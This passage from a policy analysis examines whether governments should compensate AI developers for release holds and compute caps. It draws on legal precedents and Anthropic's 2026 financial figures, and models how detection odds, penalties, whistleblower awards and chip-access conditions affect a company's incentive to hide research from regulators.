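| Banning a model permanently | Uncertain, because judges disagree on whether the rule about total loss covers anything but land |
| Delaying a release by weeks or months | Weak |

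A developer's claim is therefore strongest for hardware, which is hard to hide in large quantities, and weakest for a release hold, which may depend on the developer's own report.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is testing how far the protection of trade secrets extends. In December 2025 it sued to block a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains personal information. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, describes two claims. The bolder one is that the law amounts to outright appropriation. The other is that it fails the Penn Central test because it destroys valuable secrets that xAI had reason to think were safe.

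Hattingh doubts both, because a company can say it filters its data without revealing how. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. xAI's best argument may be that the law applies retroactively to models released since 2022, so a company can no longer avoid those disclosures by staying out of California. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not shown a threat to any actual trade secret. xAI's appeal was still pending in June.

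Musser advises regulators not to promise secrecy when they collect information, because a later claim is weaker without such a promise. That might protect a statute in court, but it would encourage developers to leave things out of their reports. For a regulator trying to reduce concealment, a firm promise of confidentiality is probably worth the legal risk. Musser's other suggestion, arbitration, fits this aim better. The pesticide law in the Monsanto case required companies to take disputes over the value of their data to arbitration before going to court. An arbitrator can usually set a price much sooner than a judge.

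### The value of an uncertain claim

A right to sue encourages honest reporting only if the developer expects to gain from it. In the earlier example of a dangerous finding, a restriction cost the developer $100 million, and the developer needed $40 million to make reporting as attractive as hiding. Suppose it has a 10% chance of winning the full $100 million in court six years later, and that money arriving so late, even with interest, is worth half as much to it as money today. The claim is then worth $5 million before legal fees, an eighth of what is needed. The chance of winning would have to be 80% for the claim alone to be worth $40 million.

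Six years may be optimistic, since the Tahoe landowners sued in 1984 and lost in 2002. A young company may not survive that long, and the managers who decide whether to report a finding may have left by the time a court rules. The law discourages governments from seizing property more than it encourages anyone to come forward.

### Awards for atomic inventions

Congress has sometimes promised in advance to compensate inventors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended private patents on inventions useful only for making nuclear material or atomic weapons. Anyone who made such an invention had to report it to the new Atomic Energy Commission, generally within 60 days, unless they had already described it in a patent application. A Patent Compensation Board heard claims from people whose patents the government had cancelled or used. Inventors without a patent could also request an award, but only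 if they had filed the report.

This is a conditional payment, and the rules for setting it avoided one of the worst problems with paying for lost profits, which is having to forecast what the inventor might have earned. The commission had to consider how useful, new and important the invention was and whether public money had helped to produce it, and it could also consider what the invention had cost to develop. A government could similarly base payment for an AI finding on its importance and the cost of the tests, although a developer with a very profitable model might still prefer to say nothing.

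The best-known award went to Enrico Fermi and other Italian physicists for a way of slowing neutrons to make them more effective in nuclear reactions. They received $300,000 in 1953, more than ten years after the atomic bomb project began using the method. The government already knew about their work, so the award is no evidence that paying inventors gets them to reveal secrets. Nobody counted the unreported inventions. There may have been few, because the government had financed most American atomic research, whereas private companies finance most frontier AI research.

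The board also consisted of the commission's own employees. An agency that judges claims against itself has a reason to keep awards small, and inventors who expect this have less reason to file.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers all kinds of technology. If a defence agency believes publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can keep renewing it. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, many of them on work done for the government.

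An inventor can claim compensation for the damage an order causes and for any government use of the invention. The inventor first files the claim with the agency that asked for the order. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of the amount it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more. An inventor who breaks the order can lose the patent and any right to compensation, and may face a fine or prison.

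Although these terms should in theory encourage compliance, and the immediate part-payment would suit an AI developer that cannot wait for a lawsuit, the government has paid few people. A congressional inquiry in 1980 found only about thirty claims since 1945, few of which had led to payment. Inventors have to prove how much they would have earned from an invention they were forbidden to describe to possible buyers. A developer would have a similar problem if the government held back its model before any customer had tried it.

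A secrecy order, like a release hold after a reported finding, applies to people who have told the government what they have. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), by the economist Daniel Gross, examines how companies responded to such orders. During the Second World War, the patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 applications, especially in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and it lifted nearly all of them when the war ended. Under the wartime law, inventors who obeyed an order could claim compensation for government use of their invention, but only after they had offered it to the government and received a patent.

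Gross found that companies shifted their patenting away from the fields in which they had received secrecy orders, and that the shift lasted until at least 1960. The orders also slowed the commercial use of the inventions and held back later work that might have built on them, but they seemed to keep sensitive technology out of public view.

This is the best available evidence that a hold can discourage later disclosure, because the change in behaviour continued after the orders ended in 1945. The evidence is still incomplete, because a company that files fewer patents may be keeping its inventions secret or may have moved its research to other fields. Gross also did not compare companies that received good compensation with companies that received little, so the study cannot show whether better payment would have prevented the shift. If AI developers reacted in the same way, even a short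 hold could reduce voluntary reporting for years.

### Extra patent life for drugs

A pharmaceutical company usually patents a drug years before it can sell it, so part of the patent term passes during testing and official review. Since 1984, US law has restored some of the lost time. In general, the company gets back half the time spent on human trials and all the time spent on review, up to a total of five years. The extension cannot leave more than 14 years of patent life after approval, and the company gets no credit for any time when it did not pursue approval diligently.

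Suppose trials take six years and the review takes 18 months. The company can claim three years for the trials and 18 months for the review, or four and a half years in total. If nine years of the patent remain at approval, the extension brings the total to 13 and a half, just inside the limit. No official has to estimate the company's losses, because an extension is worth more for a drug that sells well.

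The extension does little to encourage honest reporting, because only approved drugs receive it and a company whose trials reveal a fatal side effect gets nothing. A separate provision from 1997 is closer to a payment for information. It gives a company six more months of protection from competition for testing a drug in children at the regulator's request, even if the trial shows that the drug does not work in children. For a drug that sells $1 billion a year, those six months protect $500 million in sales, so the company has a strong reason to run the trial and much less reason to fear the result.

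Extra time at the end of a product's life would be worth much less to an AI developer than to a drug company. A successful drug may still sell well when its patent expires, but newer models overtake an AI model within months. Under a law like MONITOR, which would require approval before release, a government could instead offer faster review of a developer's next model if the developer promptly reported a dangerous finding. US drug regulators have given vouchers for faster review to companies that develop treatments for neglected tropical diseases and rare childhood diseases. The companies can sell the vouchers, and one earned with a drug for a rare childhood cancer sold for $350 million in 2015. For AI, though, reviewers would have to work faster without becoming less careful, and it would be odd to speed up review for a developer that had just reported a danger.

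### Who should bear the cost of a hold

People who favour compensation argue that everyone should share the cost of keeping a dangerous model off the market, because everyone benefits. The Supreme Court gave a similar reason for the Takings Clause in Armstrong v. United States (1960), explaining that the clause stops the government from making a few people carry burdens that in fairness belong to the public. A release hold can fall on a single company, perhaps the one that tested most carefully.

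The opposing view is that nobody should be paid for not endangering others. Governments do not pay factory owners to keep poison out of rivers. In 1887 the Supreme Court rejected a Kansas brewer's claim after the state outlawed his business, ruling that a ban on harmful uses of property is not a taking. It also seems strange for taxpayers to cover the loss on a powerful model that is too dangerous to sell if shareholders keep the profits from successful ones.

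Supporters of payment have a good answer to the factory comparison, which is that danger often depends on other people. In the 1920s Virginia ordered landowners to cut down red cedars carrying a fungus that did the cedars little harm but ruined apples in nearby orchards. The state covered the cost of felling but not the value of the trees, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1928. The cedar owners had done nothing wrong, but they lost their trees because their neighbours grew apples, which were worth more to the state. An AI model that finds software vulnerabilities is likewise dangerous partly because other companies have left their software insecure. On this view, a hold protects those companies at the developer's expense.

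The strongest argument against compensation is that it can encourage developers to build riskier models. Suppose a developer can build either a model worth $100 million with a 50% chance of a hold costing $60 million, or a safer model worth $80 million with no risk of a hold. Without compensation, the riskier model is worth $70 million on average, so the developer builds the safer one. If the government covers the whole loss, the riskier model is worth $100 million, so the developer builds that one. The safer model remains the better choice only if the payment is less than $20 million, which may be too little to persuade a developer to report a finding. Paying farmers for diseased animals creates the same conflict between encouraging precaution and encouraging reporting.

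Opponents can also point out that a hold may hurt customers, as Legion's complaint shows. It is hard to see why fairness would require the public to compensate Anthropic but not a small company that depended on it. A regulator concerned with concealment has a practical reason to treat the two differently, since Legion had no dangerous finding to report. But while that may justify paying developers to encourage disclosure, it doesn't show that they deserve the money.

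Part of the disagreement is about what a developer was entitled to do. A hold takes away a right if the law lets companies release any model that nobody has shown to be dangerous, but not if they must first show that a model is safe, as drug companies must. Congress gave drug companies extra patent life anyway, because it wanted them to keep developing drugs. A government could likewise reject the claim that developers deserve compensation and still decide that a report is worth paying for. A payment described as a reward for the report, and based on the value of the information, might be easier to defend than one for lost sales.

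Both sides might accept compensation for mistaken holds. If further tests show that a model was never dangerous, the developer has lost sales without having threatened anyone. But a payment limited to those cases would offer nothing to a developer that knows its finding is real, and the regulator most needs to hear from that developer. An agency that had to pay for its mistakes would also be slow to admit them. After the Fable 5 hold, Anthropic and the government did not agree on whether the hold had been a mistake.

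## Whether payments could be large enough and hiding risky enough

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The accounts allow a rough estimate of what a restriction would cost a leading developer, and so of how large a payment would have to be. Judging whether a developer would hide its activity also requires estimates of the value of secretly getting ahead of rivals and the chance of detection, which no accounts contain.

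### The cost of a 30-day release hold

A developer can keep selling its older models during a release hold, so it loses only the extra sales that the new model would have brought. Anthropic's recent growth gives a rough idea of their size. Its annualised revenue (roughly a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) passed $47 billion in May 2026, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026). By the end of October it was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Monthly sales therefore grew by an average of about $0.57 billion each month.

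If a hold stops this growth for 30 days and the developer catches up immediately afterwards, the developer loses half of one month's growth on average, or $0.28 billion. If it instead stays a month behind for a year, it loses another $0.57 billion in each of the next eleven months, for a total of $6.5 billion.

New models probably account for only part of the growth. Anthropic told investors that demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), so some growth must come from adding chips. OpenAI's finance chief has also said that revenue closely tracks computing capacity, as Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples* reports. The low and middle estimates in the table therefore attribute half the growth to new models.

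Lost profit is smaller than lost sales if the developer can cut its spending on computing. Anthropic had $1.70 in sales for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026), so it spent about 59 cents of each dollar of sales on computing. But some of its contracts require it to pay for capacity it does not use. Lost profit could therefore be anywhere from 41% to 100% of lost sales.

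| Restriction | Assumption | Lost sales ($ billion) | Lost profit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day hold, low | Half of growth stops; immediate recovery | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| 30-day hold, middle | Half of growth stops; a month behind for six months | 1.6 | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| 30-day hold, high | All growth stops; a month behind for a year | 6.5 | 2.7 to 6.5 |
| One-year cap on research only | Chips can serve customers instead | None at first | None at first |
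| One-year cap, a quarter of computing idle | Sales fall in proportion | 17 | 7 to 17 |
| One-year cap, total computing frozen | Sales stay at October's level | 41 | 17 to 41 |

The suspension of Fable 5 in June is only a weak test of the first three rows. Anthropic's revenue still rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third. Growth slowed from 144% to 47% (吕, 2026, *Anthropic更新招股书*), but most of the 19 days without Fable 5 fell in the second quarter, and the model had been on sale for only three days before the suspension.

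The calculation would come out very differently for OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion from September to November, nearly 20% below its projections for the quarter. A payment based on recent growth would give OpenAI nothing, although a company with flat sales may need a new model more than one with rising sales. If the payment were based on OpenAI's projections instead, it would include sales that the company expected but did not make.

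### The cost of a one-year compute cap

If a cap leaves chips idle, the simplest measure of the loss is the rent they could have earned. *Какая амортизация GPU* (2026) puts the rental price of an H100 at close to $3 an hour in August. Nebius, a cloud provider, raised its price to $4.50 in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). At those prices, leaving 100,000 H100s idle for a year costs $2.6 billion to $3.9 billion.

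Depreciation gives a much lower figure. At the 2025 purchase price of about $31,000 each, 100,000 chips lose $0.5 billion in book value a year if the owner spreads their cost over six years, or $1 billion a year if over three. Owners would currently lose more than that because a shortage has raised rents even for old chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found rents 9% to 143% above what six-year depreciation would imply. Compensation based on depreciation would therefore fall well short of most owners' losses.

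Spending on computing is a better starting point for estimating a whole company's losses. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or about $40 billion a year at that rate. If a cap idled a quarter of its computing capacity, the company would lose about $17 billion in sales. It would save up to $10 billion if it could return the chips, and nothing if it still had to pay for them.

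Freezing total computing at its October level would cost more, because Anthropic's sales have been growing fast. If sales per chip stayed the same, Anthropic would lose a year of growth at the recent pace, or about $41 billion in sales. A cap on research computing alone might increase sales until rivals released better models, because Anthropic has more demand than it can serve and could move chips from research to customers.

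A government could probably afford to compensate a developer for a short hold. The middle estimate of $1.6 billion isn't much more than the nearly $1.1 billion that the United States has paid poultry farms in compensation for bird flu. A freeze would be harder to afford. Compensating one developer for one year would cost $41 billion, more than the $39 billion Congress set aside in 2022 to subsidise chip factories over several years. If OpenAI lost the same share of its sales, the two companies together would lose $66 billion. Congress would have to vote to give this money to companies that investors value at more than a trillion dollars each.

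### Why hiding can be worth more than the lost profit

These estimates measure what a developer loses by obeying, but it may gain much more than that by continuing in secret while its rivals stop. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. That is more than 20 times its annualised revenue, so investors must be paying mainly for profits many years away, which depend on the company remaining one of the leading AI developers.

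Suppose secret research would put a developer of this size clearly ahead of its rivals and raise its value by 10%, or $175 billion. Nobody knows the true figure, but 10% is not an extreme assumption for a company whose shares rose 17% in a day. Suppose also that the penalty is $20 billion. That is severe by current standards. The European Union's AI Act caps fines on developers of general-purpose models at 3% of yearly revenue in most cases, or about $2.4 billion for Anthropic. The formulas for full and partial hiding then give the following payments.

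| Detection probability | Payment to stop full hiding ($ billion) | Payment to stop partial hiding ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 | 1,555 |
| 0.4 | 97 | 243 |
| 0.8 | 19 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic could hide only some of its AI activity, since everyone knows the company exists, so the last column applies. No government would pay $243 billion a year to one company. At a detection probability of 0.9, the penalty alone is enough to deter hiding.

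Being first may become more valuable as AI does more of the research. According to 吕, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its future models might soon double the 2018–2024 pace of AI progress, although it had not found that any existing model did so. At that pace, a developer that continued in secret for six months would gain a year's progress at the old rate. Barnett thinks the temptation may be especially strong with models that automate research, because their danger is less obvious than that of models that can cause harm directly.

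A lead can also matter to a government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that American developers and policymakers fear losing the lead to China if the United States slows down alone. A developer that shares this fear might see its secret project as patriotic and expect officials to forgive it. It would then expect a penalty well below the one set by law.

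The sums are far more manageable for a release hold. If hiding a test result would spare a developer a $1.6 billion loss but carried a 20% chance of detection and a $2 billion penalty if caught, a payment of about $0.9 billion would be enough to make it report the result. The formula for full hiding applies here because the developer either reports the result or doesn't.

### When paying one developer affects another

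Axios describes the race between AI developers as a prisoner's dilemma. All of them would be safer if they slowed down together, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. The payment needed to change this depends on whether a developer is motivated more by fear of falling behind or by the appeal of getting ahead.

Suppose two developers each face a detection probability of 0.5 and a penalty of 20, and both could hide their research entirely. A developer that mainly fears falling behind gains 40 from hiding if its rival obeys, and 100 if its rival hides too, because it would lose its customers if it alone obeyed. A developer that mainly hopes for a lead gains 100 from hiding if its rival obeys, and 40 if its rival hides too.

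| Developer's main motive | Payment needed if the rival obeys | Payment needed if the rival hides |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of falling behind | 10 | 40 |
| Hope of a lead | 40 | 10 |

If both developers are afraid of falling behind, paying only one is wasteful. The unpaid developer still gains 10 on average by hiding, so it hides, and the government then has to pay the other 40 to make it honest. By offering 10 to each, the government can make both honest for 20 in total.

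This works only if each developer expects the other to obey. If they suspect each other, both need 40, and the offer of 10 fails. The government could instead offer one developer 40 and the other 10. The first would obey whatever it believed about its rival, and the second, knowing this, would accept 10. But unequal payments to rivals would be hard to defend, and inspections whose results both could see might reassure them without the extra payment.

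Paying only one developer does more harm if both hope to gain a lead. Once the first obeys, the second's expected gain from hiding, after penalties, rises from 10 to 40. The government therefore has to pay each developer 40, or 80 in total. Any developer outside the scheme, including a foreign one, creates the same problem.

The employees who asked in July for help with a slowdown described something close to the first case, in which companies would stop if others did. But a company's motive may depend on its position in the race. A developer in third place probably worries about falling further behind, while one that believes it is months from automating its research has more to gain if everyone else stops.

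### Decisive leads and state projects

Some developers may expect a lead so large that nobody could catch up. If the gain from hiding is $1 trillion, the penalty is $50 billion and the detection probability is 0.9, stopping partial hiding still takes a payment of $61 billion. If the detection probability is 0.8, it takes $200 billion. Managers may also care little about money if they think they are deciding who will control the most powerful technology in history, or believe they would use it more safely than their rivals.

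Penalties have a similar weakness, since a company with a decisive lead may become too important to punish. Deterrence therefore depends on the chance of detection before the project succeeds, which can be much lower than the chance of detection within a year. If a regulator has a 90% chance of finding a project within a year, and the chance is the same each month, it has only a 44% chance of finding it within three months.

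Barnett adds that catching such a project late might not undo it. Developers keep many copies of a model during training, and nobody has found a way to prove that a developer has deleted them all. If the model is dangerous, the government would have to monitor the developer's computing indefinitely, and getting the payment back would do little to make up for that.

For a state project, other governments would have to provide the payment, perhaps as a share of advanced chips or lower tariffs. Those governments would need to verify compliance, and Barnett expects states to resist inspections of military data centres. A state's main reason to comply would probably be confidence that its rivals were complying too. The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a precedent for intrusive inspections without payment.

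### How likely detection is

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how someone uses thousands of AI chips over several months. Three rely on equipment: security features built into chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. In principle, each could verify compliance on its own if governments fully developed it.

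Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around the first three layers, which rely on equipment, until researchers make substantial progress on them. Governments could start using the other three with relatively little preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

Combining several detection methods helps most if they fail for different reasons. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each have an independent 30% chance of exposing a project, the chance that at least one does is 66%. But a group loyal enough to produce no whistleblowers would probably also get through interviews. If whistleblowing and interviews always succeed or fail together, the chance of exposure drops to 51%.

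Nobody has measured how likely any kind of AI concealment is to be detected. The ranges below are rough assumptions for a company in a country with a capable regulator. A state hiding its own project would be harder to catch.

| Hidden activity | Best sources of evidence | Assumed chance of detection within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Site with 10,000 chips or more | Satellites, power supply, sales records | 0.8 to 0.95 |
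| Cluster of about 100 chips | Sales records, informants | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Undeclared research at a declared site | Staff, auditors, later chip monitoring | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Undeclared use of a finished model by staff | Staff, computer logs | 0.1 to 0.4 |

Large sites get the highest range because they leave many records outside the company. But Barnett warns that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast, and that even a small share of the total could be enough to support a large training run.

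Research at a declared site is the most important case for a leading developer, which does not need a secret building if it can hide the work there. At a detection probability of 0.5, the developer with $175 billion to gain would need a payment of $155 billion.

The low range for internal use of a finished model will matter more as models take over research, because such use will probably become more common.

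AI Futures Project has modelled a covert national project under its Plan A, in which governments agree to track chips and monitor their use. The model assumes that the covert project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading developers had before the agreement. The group estimates a chance of around 10% that such a project would build AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected. The remaining 90% includes many projects that would fail undetected, so the chance of detection is below 90%. The group sees a higher chance, about 50%, that the agreement itself would end or seriously weaken over the same period.

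### Smuggled chips

The smuggling of AI chips to China gives some idea of how much concealment to expect when a rule offers no compensation. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

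The range is wide because investigators have to work from news reports, seizures and sellers' advertisements. Even the lowest estimate is large compared with the 16-chip clusters that the MIRI treaty is meant to find. The chips in the middle estimate would be worth about $4.3 billion at $31,000 each.

These figures show that concealment is common where a rule stops people from buying something they badly want. They are less useful for judging whether compensation reduces concealment, because no similar country has had the same rule with payments. The dealers and buyers of smuggled chips are also not the people a government would compensate. Paying an American developer does not deter a dealer who earns a margin on each smuggled chip, and a buyer willing to pay more than the market price would not sell the chip to the government at that price. Better sales records and checks on distributors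 address both dealers and buyers.

### Who gets the money and who knows the secret

A payment to a company benefits its shareholders, but the people who know about a secret project are mainly some of its staff. The payment can influence them through their own shares, but only slightly. Suppose an engineer owns $5 million of shares in a developer worth $1.75 trillion. If the government pays the company $1.6 billion, the engineer's portion is about $4,600. If a secret project raises the company's value by 10%, the engineer gains $500,000. The payment also gives the engineer no reason to report the project, and they could lose their job for reporting it.

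The managers who would approve such a project have even more at stake. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Amodei and his six co-founders together owned about 10% of Anthropic, worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price. They would gain about $15 billion from a 10% rise in the share price, compared with $160 million from the payment.

Anthropic has an unusual safeguard against this. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. Directors chosen this way may care less about a lead than shareholders do, but a payment will not influence them much either. They can prevent concealment only if someone tells them about it.

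Most investors will not know about a hidden project. Those who own shares only in the developer hiding it would benefit if it succeeded. But many large investors, such as Nvidia, own shares in several developers, as do index funds, which buy shares in every large listed company. These investors gain less if one developer takes customers from another, so they have a reason to want every developer to obey the restrictions and could press for independent audits. A listed company that hides a serious violation may also be misleading its shareholders, which gives investors a reason to sue and a securities regulator a reason to investigate.

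Cloud providers know how much computing a developer uses, and they could lose a great deal from a cap. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX over many years, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). If the developer must pay for unused capacity, it bears the loss, and much of its compensation goes to the provider. If the cap cancels the contracts, the provider bears the loss and has a reason to ignore suspicious activity that brings in revenue. A government could address this by requiring providers to report unusual use and penalising those that do not.

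Chip sellers know where they sent their products but usually not what customers do with them. A long cap would reduce their future sales by far more than any government would pay. Several, including Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, have also invested in Anthropic. The risk of losing permission to export is a stronger incentive than payment, since a seller can lose it for failing to check its customers.

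### A dollar of compensation compared with other tools

The developer in the earlier example could gain $175 billion and faces a penalty of $20 billion with a detection probability of 0.4. The government needs a repayable payment of $243 billion to stop partial hiding. Spending $1 billion on compensation covers $1 billion of that, while raising the detection probability to 0.41 reduces the necessary payment by almost $11 billion.

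The first billion dollars is therefore much better spent on inspections if they improve detection at all. For comparison, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, had a budget of about $190 million in 2024. The benefit shrinks as detection improves. Raising the probability of detection from 0.80 to 0.81 reduces the payment by less than $3 billion, and the last few percentage points may be the most expensive to gain.

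Whistleblower awards pay people who know about hidden violations to report them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a case if the penalties exceed $1 million. The awards are funded by penalties, not taxes. Since 2011 the SEC has awarded more than $2 billion to several hundred people, and by 2022 their information had led to orders for more than $6 billion in penalties and repaid profits. It received about 25,000 tips in 2024, more than half of them from two people, so a similar AI programme would need staff to sort through many useless reports.

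The SEC's totals cannot show how much fraud the awards prevented or how many informants would have come forward without them. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds studied in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered. In industries without such rewards, the figure was 14%. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap is large.

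If 50 people know about a secret project and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If awards for reporting double each person's chance to 4%, the chance that at least one reports it rises to 87%, and the payment needed to stop partial hiding falls from $80 billion to $6 billion. With only 10 people, the same awards raise the chance from 18% to 34%, and the payment needed is still about $330 billion. Awards would be much less effective if AI systems did the work of most of the staff.

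There may also be no large fine to pay an award from in AI cases, especially if the regulator stops a project early. A fixed minimum award would solve this problem. For the engineer with $5 million of shares, the minimum would have to cover years of lost salary and a possible fall in the shares' value, so $10 million or $20 million seems more realistic than a token sum. Even that would be a tiny fraction of the cost of compensating the company.

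Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes making access to advanced chips conditional on compliance. A developer that refused oversight could not accumulate the chips it needs for a frontier training run. Countries could likewise import such chips only if they met international standards. Belfield thinks this is practical because many steps in chip production involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 for each item that nuclear suppliers control.

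Losing access to chips works like a penalty. If it froze a developer's computing for a year, it would cost the developer up to $41 billion, by the earlier estimate, and raise the total penalty from $20 billion to as much as $61 billion. The payment needed to stop partial hiding would fall by the same amount, at almost no public expense. The threat is weaker against a developer that already has all the chips it needs, and Belfield acknowledges that his plans would be less compelling if better algorithms made large clusters unnecessary. The threat would also add almost nothing under a cap that already stops developers from adding chips.

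| Tool | Effect on the payment of $243 billion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion of repayable compensation | Covers $1 billion | Every honest developer receives it |
| One more percentage point of detection | Reduces it by $11 billion | Hard to achieve for research and internal use |
| Loss of chip access for a year | Reduces it by up to $41 billion | Developers may already have enough chips |

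### Combinations for different kinds of concealment

In the model, the best approach to a leading developer under a compute cap is to spend on detection first, then threaten to withdraw chip access, and pay cash only to offset any remaining incentive to hide activity. With a detection probability of 0.7 and a total penalty of $61 billion, the necessary payment is $14 billion instead of $243 billion, and at a probability of 0.75 no payment is needed. Letting the developer keep growing its customer business makes the threat credible because it gives the developer something to lose that it values every year.

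Compensation has a larger role when a developer finds a dangerous capability. A public budget could cover the loss from a short hold, and the finding may be impossible to discover without the developer's help. Paying around $1 billion for a prompt report, and rewarding staff who reveal a hidden finding, could change the developer's decision about whether to report at a reasonable cost. But the developer would have to trust the government to pay. Reuters reports that in February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and a company with that experience may want an independent body to hold the money.

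Small clusters also favour payment, combined with the tracing of sales records, since most of their owners have little to gain from a lead.

Payment is least effective against a developer that expects to gain a decisive lead, or against a government running its own project. Limiting the chip supply would slow both, however likely they thought they were to succeed.
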